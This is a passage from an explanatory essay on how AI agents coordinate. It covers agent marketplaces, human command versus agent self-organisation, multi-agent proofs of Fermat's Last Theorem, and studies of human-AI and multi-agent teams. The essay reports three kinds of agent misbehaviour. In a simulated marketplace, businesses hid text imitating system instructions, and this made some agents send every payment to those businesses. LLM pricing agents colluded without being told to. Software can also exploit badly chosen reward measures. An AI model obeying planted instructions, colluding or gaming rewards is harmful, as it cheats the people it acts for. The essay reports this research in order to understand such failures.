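| Mapping team's bid | 20 | 70 |
| Result | Medical team pays 20 | Mapping team pays 30 |

The medical team values its truck at 80 and has 80 credits left, for a total of 160. It would value the mapping team's drone and remaining 70 credits at only 100. The mapping team values its own drone and credits at 140 and the medical team's truck and credits at 100, so neither team wants to swap.

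Tomašev and colleagues would also pass payment down the chain of agents that contributed to a result. If the coordinator's agent consults a weather agent, which buys data from a sensor agent, each would earn according to how useful its part was. This resembles the balloon scheme, but halving the payment at each step wouldn't work here, because an agent's position in the chain doesn't show how much it contributed.

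To test whether agents can trade sensibly, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated markets in *Magentic Marketplace* with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to search, question the businesses' agents and pay for one offer. Its score was the value of the request, if the offer fully satisfied it, minus the price.

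Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they received the three best-matching businesses at the start, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. Showing 100 restaurants in the search results instead of 3 also reduced customers' total gain, by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

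Every model also favoured the first offer. Agents accepted it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and almost never took the third, which gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but in a lasting market it would reward businesses for answering quickly rather than for improving what they sell. Smith's protocol suggests the simple remedy of holding all bids until the closing time and then presenting them together in random order.

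Some businesses in the simulation cheated by inventing awards and reviews, or by hiding text in their descriptions that imitated system instructions and told customers' agents to choose them. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the businesses that used them. Newer models may well do better on all these tests. Agents in a real market could also learn from earlier trades, which the simulated agents had no chance to do.

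### Equal budgets and unequal agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), software agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each had a budget of 100 dollars. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language without consulting them. In the market whose results counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One employee received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Of the employees asked, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

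Anthropic ran three other versions without exchanging the goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent instead of one running on the larger Opus model. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller received 2.68 dollars more on average and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less, in a market where the median price was 12 dollars. Opus sold a broken bicycle for 65 dollars, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for 38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

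The people with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 was even-handed, they rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results Haiku got.

The participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents, trading with colleagues, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to other markets. But the experiment shows a weakness in the proposal for equal currency, because everyone had 100 dollars and those with better agents still came out ahead. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that capable agents may bid more effectively with the same budget. In the rescue, the coordinator could supply every organisation with the same bidding agent, or use an auction in which honest bids are best, so clever bargaining gains nothing. The auction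 is the safer choice because an organisation that distrusts the coordinator may refuse the supplied agent.

### Bidders who cooperate with each other

Vickrey's auction protects against a lone bidder who exaggerates, but not against bidders who agree on their bids. If the group with costs of 600 dollars stays out of the survey auction, the cheapest group receives 900 instead of 600, and the two can share the extra 300. The coordinator could refuse to pay more than 650, which would cut their gain to 50, but choosing that limit requires some idea of the costs that the auction was supposed to reveal.

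Agents may collude without an explicit agreement. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language-model agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Such behaviour is a risk in a rescue, because the same few organisations bid against each other every day and can learn what to expect. Openness helps because independent newcomers make collusion harder.

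### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

An incentive scheme rewards what the organiser can measure, which may not be what the organiser wants. Jennings and colleagues describe workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a market for very small online tasks, who complete as many tasks as they can with as little effort as possible. In volunteer science projects, people often choose the tasks they enjoy over those the project needs most. Software can also exploit a badly chosen measure, potentially thousands of times before anyone checks.

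Suppose the coordinator pays 10 dollars for each street surveyed. A clear street takes two minutes and one full of rubble takes thirty, so a volunteer can earn 150 dollars on clear streets in the time it takes to survey one blocked street. Volunteers will therefore favor clear streets, and the coordinator will mostly learn about places that need no help. Paying 150 dollars for a blocked street would make the pay per minute equal, but the coordinator would have to know which streets are blocked, which the survey was meant to find out.

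Hidden checks like MyHeartMap's 200 secret devices catch invented or careless reports, but they don't make anyone go to the difficult streets. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when only some parts of a job can be measured, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest, so a fixed wage can produce better work. For the survey, the coordinator might pay volunteers by the hour and tell them which streets to visit. That works only if the volunteers are willing to take instructions and someone at headquarters knows enough to give them.

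## The opposed views that people should stay in command and that capable agents should organise themselves

In a rescue with hundreds of agents, a person or a single agent could decide who searches which street, or the agents could divide the streets among themselves. One view is that people should keep the power to decide, however capable the software becomes. The opposing view is that capable agents will organise the work better than any scheme a person designs for them.

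### The case for human command

In his 2020 article *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman puts human control and automation on separate scales. A bicycle gives its rider a great deal of control with almost no automation. An airbag is the reverse, because no driver could react in time. For most systems that matter, Shneiderman wants plenty of both, which he thinks makes them "reliable, safe & trustworthy". One of his examples is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief by pressing a button but blocks an overdose.

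He cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about too much automation. Its software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor, and the pilots could not regain control. Two crashes killed 346 people.

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face take a stricter position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code without limits set by a developer. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and they oppose building the top one. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews had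 gone to their stations before staff compared the separate warning systems and found no attack.

Coding agents now write and run new programs every day, so the line Mitchell and her colleagues draw between permitted and unpermitted agents has to depend on the limits around the agent. An agent that writes code inside a sealed test machine is permitted, but the same agent with open access to a power grid probably isn't.

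### What Article 14 requires

European Union law requires a moderate form of human command. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes dispatching ambulances, police and fire crews, so Article 14 would cover an agent that dispatched them in the disaster scenario.

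Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely, for instance from camera images. In most cases, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent could therefore send out ambulances on its own, as long as a trained person could follow what it was doing and intervene.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

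### Reasons that better agents would and wouldn't remove

Supporters of human command usually give several reasons at once, and these justify different amounts of it.

*Irreversible harm* is a reason for agents to stop for human approval before particular actions. This risk does not fall in proportion to agents' error rates, because people give better agents more to do. A coordinator who makes 100 dispatch decisions and gets one in 50 wrong makes two mistakes. Agents that make 10,000 such decisions and get one in 1,000 wrong make ten. If they all run on the same model, they may also make the same mistake at the same moment. But waiting for approval can do irreversible harm too if a patient is already in danger.

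*Legitimacy* concerns who has the right to decide. Whether to search the hospital district or the poorer, more crowded one first depends partly on whose claims count for more. No gain in accuracy will give an agent the right to decide this for the residents, who can challenge or vote out an official. Legitimacy therefore requires people to choose the priorities, but an agent may still apply them to each call.

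Accountability requires a person or organisation that can pay compensation or lose a licence, and a software agent can do neither. Whoever is held accountable must also have had enough control over the result for this to be fair. A coordinator who clicks "approve" 400 times an hour is blamed for results they don't control.

*Errors of judgement* are the reason most likely to weaken as models improve, and the easiest to test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. When staff graded the work by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse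 existing ideas and settle for a first attempt, and they struggled to identify the important findings.

The agents also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias complicates self-organisation, because a team of agents has to decide whose result to keep. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The tasks and the standard came from a single employer, so the scores may not apply to other workplaces. The scores support having a person judge the finished research, which is a much weaker requirement than having them direct every step.

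### The case for letting agents organise themselves

The case for self-organisation draws on an older argument about AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs. This helps at first, but "in the long run it plateaus and even inhibits further progress". General methods that use more computing power then overtake these programs.

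The same objection applies to fixed roles and workflows for agents, because they reflect somebody's guess about what a model can't do. Suppose an early design for the rescue has one agent extract addresses from incoming messages and another plan the visits. A resident writes that the water is rising and her mother can't climb stairs. The first agent passes on only the address, so the planner puts it in the queue with the others. A newer model could read the message and plan the visit itself, but the workflow still splits the two jobs between agents.

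Some practical evidence suggests that such designs go out of date quickly. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, recall that when they began turning their papers into computer-checked proofs in February and March 2026, they had to design or invoke special workflows. By November this was "largely unnecessary". Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, extend the argument to incentives. They expect agents to coordinate through goals stated in ordinary language instead of numerical rewards that engineers tune by hand. They propose experiments on this but do not run them.

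### How agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest demonstrations so far come from mathematics. Formalising a theorem means rewriting its proof in a programming language such as Lean, including the steps a human author would skip, so that a computer can check every step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents at Anthropic did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which mathematicians had expected to take years.

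Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed by Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University. The platform keeps a shared graph in which each statement points to the smaller statements its proof depends on. Any agent could split a hard statement into parts, and the others could check the graph for parts that were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, so agents didn't overwrite each other's work.

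People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. They sometimes commented on priorities, for example "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

The agents also reviewed each other's plans. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma, but another agent found the counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued through. No agent had yet wasted time on a proof that relied on the lemma. The agents were worse at predicting how long work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening.

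To merge the work, the platform marked a statement as proved once its own proof and the proofs of all the statements it relied on had passed. But it checked each proof separately, assuming the statements it relied on were true. So after the last proof passed, an agent told colleagues that the theorem was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems as a single project outside the platform, and two external checking tools accepted the result.

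### A repeat with 1,000 agents, and a proof of 15,000 pages

Anthropic later repeated the Fermat proof without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers. The lead was told to split up the problem and assign the parts. The agents used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes, and submitted proofs to a common store of code, where a grader checked them. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces) as the earlier effort, and their proof was a seventh as long.

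This is the best evidence that a purpose-built platform can become unnecessary. But the agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and 47 lemmas already proved in the first project. They also ran on a newer model, so the comparison can't show how much the freer organisation contributed. People also set the boundaries. Each agent worked on a sealed machine without internet access, and a program checked every command before it ran.

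Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, took on a longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days. They started from a blueprint. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors, four of them core. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the proof was divided into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

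| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, repeat | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| People during the work | Occasional comments on priorities | No steering | Engineers and mathematicians directing the agents |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines | 43.1 million lines |

The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published classification. Because of the most serious one, part of the proof needed a different route, which Huxiu reports Axiom worked out with two experts in the field, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. The project with the most human direction was therefore also the one whose published plan turned out to be wrong. This may be a coincidence, but one would expect experts to be most useful when a plan is wrong.

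Even among agents, some central direction seems to help. *Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) added a coordinator that has access to the whole proof and the reasons each attempt failed, and can withdraw a flawed part of the plan. With Claude Opus 5, the system proved 34 of 48 research-level theorems, while the model's ordinary coding agent proved 19. The coordinator was itself software, so the result supports central coordination but doesn't show that people should be in command.

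### What the proof checker contributed

The proof checker Lean rejects invalid proofs, so agents can build on each other's results without trusting each other. In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) open their platform to "anyone with an agent" for this reason. In a rescue, however, no program can confirm that a team evacuated the right street, and other teams may act on a mistake before anyone discovers it.

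Software is an intermediate case. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. Without active human intervention, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system. When they all got stuck on the same fault, Carlini changed the test so that an established compiler handled most of the files, which let each agent look for faults in a different part. He had to design a test that guided their work, although he didn't direct the agents himself.

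A checker also tests only part of what people want. Anthropic's first Fermat proof is correct, but about a fifth of the lines in its proof files duplicate material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Working in separate files let the agents work in parallel but gave them little reason to share material. When Lean was updated, 5,672 of the proof files needed individual repair. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that a rushed effort would probably "do lasting damage". Liehr and colleagues add that Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author thinks it means.

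Researchers could test how much the checker contributed to these successes by repeating the Fermat run and withholding Lean's results until the end. The agents would have to rely on each other's reviews, as they would in most open settings. Many false lemmas in the finished proof would suggest that self-organisation depends on an outside test.

### Delegating a task and ceding authority

*Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), Anthropic's advice to companies, combines the two views. It recommends defined roles for every person and agent, and says that at Anthropic people choose which agents may propose new projects and always set the overall goal. Agents get more freedom one type of task at a time, after repeated successes, and engineers have assigned them 500 bug fixes to make independently. But the guide also warns that guardrails that used to help "may constrain a smarter model".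 It draws on the company's experience and promotes one of its products, so it is better evidence of current practice than of what works best.

The disagreement became public in November 2026, when Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both publicly supported keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood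 by its report.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but the importance of a decision doesn't determine which side it falls on. Authority passes to an agent when it chooses the goals itself, or when nobody can overrule it or withdraw the task. A passenger in a driverless car leaves life-and-death decisions to software and may have no time to correct it, but this is still delegation because the passenger chose the destination and the authorities can take the cars off the road.

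Most self-organisation in the proof projects was delegation in this sense. The agents decided how to split up the theorem, but not which theorem to prove, and people could have stopped them at any time. Both Shneiderman and a regulator applying Article 14 could accept much of that.

The two views conflict when something happens that the original instructions don't cover. Suppose a dam is about to fail, and the only way to save the town is to open a gate that will flood a village. There are ten minutes to act, and the agents have a better forecast than the official in charge. If people are kept in command to prevent errors of judgement, perhaps the agents should decide. If they are kept in command because such decisions need legitimate authority, the official should decide, even if that takes longer, or should have set the rule beforehand. More accurate forecasts wouldn't resolve this disagreement.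 Experiments can answer the separate question of whether the official could understand the situation in ten minutes.

People who delegate work to agents can also lose authority without anyone choosing it. A coordinator who has approved the agents' plans for a year may still have the right to reject one but no longer know how to make another. Organisations could check for this by taking a task away from the agents for a day and seeing whether their people can still do it.

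## When does adding a person or another agent improve results?

An official may have the right to make a decision, and an agent could not gain that right by being more accurate. Experiments can't test whether someone has such a right, but they can measure whether involving a person improves the result and whether several agents do better than one.

### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose responders use an agent to spot stranded people in drone images. The agent provides *augmentation* if responders find more people with it than without it. There is *synergy* if responders and agent together do better than either does alone, so testing for synergy also requires testing the agent without responders.

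Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. Two of them came out like this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Augmentation and synergy |

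People who checked hotel reviews did much better with the AI, but the AI would have done better still without them.

A study that makes only one of the comparisons can also miss something important. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with access to a language model and 74 per cent for those without, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access, so the doctors gained little from the model even though it was better at the task than they were.

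When the law requires a person to decide, the relevant measure is augmentation, which is whether the person performs better with the agent than alone. If the agent could do the job alone, the accuracy argument for adding a person depends on synergy, which is whether the two together perform better than either one alone.

### The average over 420 papers

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on people working with generative AI. By October 2026 their analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. To compare results measured in different units, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

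People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = -0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. It is also a demanding comparison, because researchers know which partner was better after seeing the scores, but a coordinator has to choose beforehand.

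The 2024 analysis by the same three researchers gave 0.64 and -0.23. It covered 370 results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI, and the two analyses share almost no studies. The figures show that generative AI has not, on average, removed the loss, but they don't show that combinations have become worse, because the margins of error around -0.23 and -0.35 overlap.

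The averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because about 93 per cent of the variation among results in the 2026 analysis reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The loss shrank to -0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

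AI agents searched for the papers, decided which qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A separate auditing agent, built on a different company's model, found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes for the 30 papers it checked.

### When combinations do better

In the 2024 data, the result depended heavily on who was better at the task alone. The combination beat both partners when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = -0.54). In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own. If so, losses should become more common as models overtake people at more tasks, unless people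 and models start working together differently.

Dividing the work between people and AI may improve results. In the 2026 analysis, studies where they handled different parts of the task showed more augmentation and synergy. In 2024, only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, too few to tell whether it helped.

This link doesn't show that dividing the work causes the improvement. Researchers probably divide the work mainly in tasks that split cleanly, and people and AI might do well together on those tasks anyway. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features of the studies one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so some links will have appeared by chance. The results for AI explanations are another reason for caution, because explanations made no significant difference in 2024 but were associated with larger gains over people alone in 2026.

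Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested one way to divide work between people and a model in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They took the questions on which GPT-5-mini had been least confident. The model split each question into parts and answered them, and people answered the parts on which it was unsure. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search. It made no difference to detecting deception, probably because the parts dealt with what a conversation was about, not whether someone in it was deceiving. The test set had only 122 questions across all the tasks, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

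### Why advice can waste a good answer

Usually an AI advises and a person decides, which requires the person to recognise good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this with an arrangement that removes that requirement by having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The study simulated this arrangement with more than 41,000 existing judgements from 10 datasets, about matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and the chance that someone will be rearrested.

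The tie-breaker method was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The difference came from cases in which the AI and the first person disagreed:

| When they disagreed | Share of all cases | Correct after advice | Correct after a tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer. That protected them when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right more often. In 100 typical cases, advice would lead to the correct answer in about 18 of the 34 disagreements, and the tie-breaker would do so in about 21.

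The method needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. It also needs people who can do the task. In one dataset of hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, so the tie-break was little better than chance, and the method did worse than advice with an explanation.

### How different errors cancel

Two weaker judges can improve on a stronger one if they make different mistakes. Suppose an agent is right about 80 per cent of drone images, and two responders judge the same images, each with a probability *p* of being right. The majority of the three decides, as in the tie-breaker method. The responders then overrule the agent only when both disagree with it. If everyone's errors are independent, the effects are:

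- corrected mistakes: 0.2 × *p*²
- spoiled right answers: 0.8 × (1 - *p*)²

When *p* is 0.7, the responders correct 9.8 per cent of the images and spoil 7.2 per cent, so accuracy rises from 80 to 82.6 per cent. When *p* is 0.6, they spoil more than they correct, and accuracy falls to 74.4 per cent. The responders improve accuracy when *p* is above two-thirds, so they can be considerably less accurate than the agent and still help.

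But errors are seldom independent. If the agent fails mostly on foggy images that people can't read either, the responders will correct few of its mistakes and still change some of its right answers to wrong ones. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, individuals working without AI were right 67.8 per cent of the time, and majority votes raised this to 70.5 per cent. If their errors had been independent, voting would have raised it to 75.6 per cent. People who had AI help during the task made more varied mistakes and gained more from voting, although AI advice might be expected to make mistakes more alike. A theoretical paper, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), includes both the correlation between human and machine errors and how well confidence tracks accuracy.

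Errors cancel more easily when there are many possible wrong answers, because mistaken judges are then less likely to agree. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses by doctors with the answers of five language models on 2,133 written cases. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on, weighted by the source's accuracy on other cases.

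Suppose a model and two doctors have equal weight. Each ranks a different wrong diagnosis first, but all three rank the correct one, a blood clot in the lung, second. Each wrong diagnosis gets 1 point and the clot gets 1.5, half a point from each member, so the group ranks the correct diagnosis first even though no member did.

Groups that included both doctors and models did better than groups of only doctors or only models. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In 30 to 38 per cent of those cases, an individual doctor had listed it. Adding one of the two best models to a group helped more than adding another doctor.

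The doctors and models in the study never worked together; a formula combined their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* notes that the study used written cases rather than patients and didn't cover treatment. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old.

As models improve, people may have less to correct. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 per cent of questions correctly, while the majority answer of people recruited online was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so perfect choices between the two would have reached 77.8 per cent. Choosing by confidence reached 69.3 per cent, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

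The AI's confidence was more useful in an earlier study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Overall, the AI scored 87.7 per cent and people scored 75.1. But on the 280 items where the AI was least confident, people scored 71.3 per cent and the AI 60.5, so sending those items to people beat using the AI alone. The two studies used different tasks, and experts might have corrected more of GPT-5-mini's mistakes than online recruits did. Even so, knowing which cases to give to people seems to matter as much as how well those people do the task.

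### Working together instead of pooling answers

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5 per cent right. GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 39 per cent.

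Conversation with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, and conversation with Llama raised it by 16. Both pairings also did better than the better partner alone, so they showed synergy as well as augmentation. People improved even on questions that the model couldn't answer by itself, so copying its answers cannot explain all of the improvement.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an experiment in which people received the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. On average, people with AI still did better than either people or the AI alone, but they did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. This suggests that being able to question the AI matters, although the two experiments also differed in their participants, questions and models. People who were better at working out what the AI knew gained more from conversing with it,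 but were no better at solving problems alone. An organisation that picks its best solo performers to work with agents may therefore pick some of the wrong people.

Longer projects involve dividing up work as well as answering questions. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent running on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write text, choose and generate images, and send messages. The pairs made 11,024 advertisements.

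People with an agent made 50 per cent more advertisements each. Independent raters judged their text better but their images worse, and their advertisements were more alike. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did about equally well in clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. Better text was associated with slightly more clicks and longer reading.

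Like the synthetic-pilot experiments, this one replaced a human partner with software. Neither the people nor the agent worked alone, so the result measures neither augmentation nor synergy. It shows that an agent can replace part of a second person's work, though two people still made more advertisements in total than one person with an agent.

### Adding agents to agents

An organisation can also leave people out and add more agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

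- *Independent*: the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- *Centralised*: a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- *Decentralised*: the agents debate until they agree.
- *Hybrid*: a coordinator directs the agents, which can also message each other.

The experiments covered 260 combinations of model, team and task. The team and the single agent had the same total computing budget, so any gain had to come from how the agents worked together.

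| Task | One agent's success | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | -35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | -11% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | -14.9% | -2.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | -19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | -70.0% | -39.1% |

The last two columns show changes relative to the single agent, so +80.8 per cent in financial analysis means success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. The change averaged -0.3 per cent across all tasks and teams.

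The best and worst cases differ mainly in whether the work can be split. In financial analysis, one agent can study a company's official filings while others study its operations and the news. In crafting, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and had another check the inventory, which all of them could already see. Their messages used up budget that a single agent would have used for the task.

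Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is plausible, since a good agent leaves less to improve and coordination still takes effort. But the statistical support is weaker than they suggest. The term for this effect in their model is no longer significant once they allow for having only six sets of tasks. A different finding remains significant, that teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well. The table also has exceptions, since some teams gained on office tasks and lost on command-line tasks. The 45 per cent figure is best treated as a reason to test a single agent first.

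### What "17 times the errors" means

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These factors are estimates, based on records of the agents' reasoning, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not counts of wrong answers. Overall, the single agent failed 53.4 per cent of tasks, while independent teams, which worked without checks, failed 63.0 per cent, or about 1.2 times as many. Central checking brought the failure rate back to 53.7 per cent, roughly the single agent's level.

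The independent teams were also an unusually weak design. Nothing compared the agents' answers, so their different errors couldn't cancel out, as even a simple vote would have allowed. Decentralised teams, in which the agents checked each other, failed 52.3 per cent of tasks. The advantage seems to come from having some kind of check, whether or not it is central.

A check helps less if the checkers tend to miss the same errors. Mixing models can make errors more varied, but a weak member can also make the team worse. Kim and colleagues tested teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on web research. With a coordinator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. In debates, they scored 2 points higher.

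### How teams of agents fail

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways in which teams of language-model agents fail. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, the taxonomy has three groups, which are easy to picture in the rescue:

- *Specification*: the coordinator's instructions don't say whether "search the school" includes the sports field.
- *Misalignment between agents*: one agent learns that a bridge is closed but doesn't tell the agent planning the route.
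- *Verification*: an agent reports that the area is clear, and nobody compares the images with the map.

These failures need different remedies. A more capable model might detect the unclear instruction, but it can't use information that another agent hasn't shared.

Recent coordination benchmarks concentrate on this second problem. A single agent could attempt any of Kim's tasks, so splitting them up was a choice. In *CollabSim* and in the scheduling tests by Chugh, Singh and colleagues, each agent served a different party or held something the others needed, as in most open systems. The scheduling agents did far better once each kept all its conversations in one context. Both that result and Kim's losses on crafting suggest that spreading information over separate conversations causes much of the drop in performance.

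### Whether newer models change the pattern

Kim's main tests used nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 families. The researchers later tried three newer ones on web research only:

| Model | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

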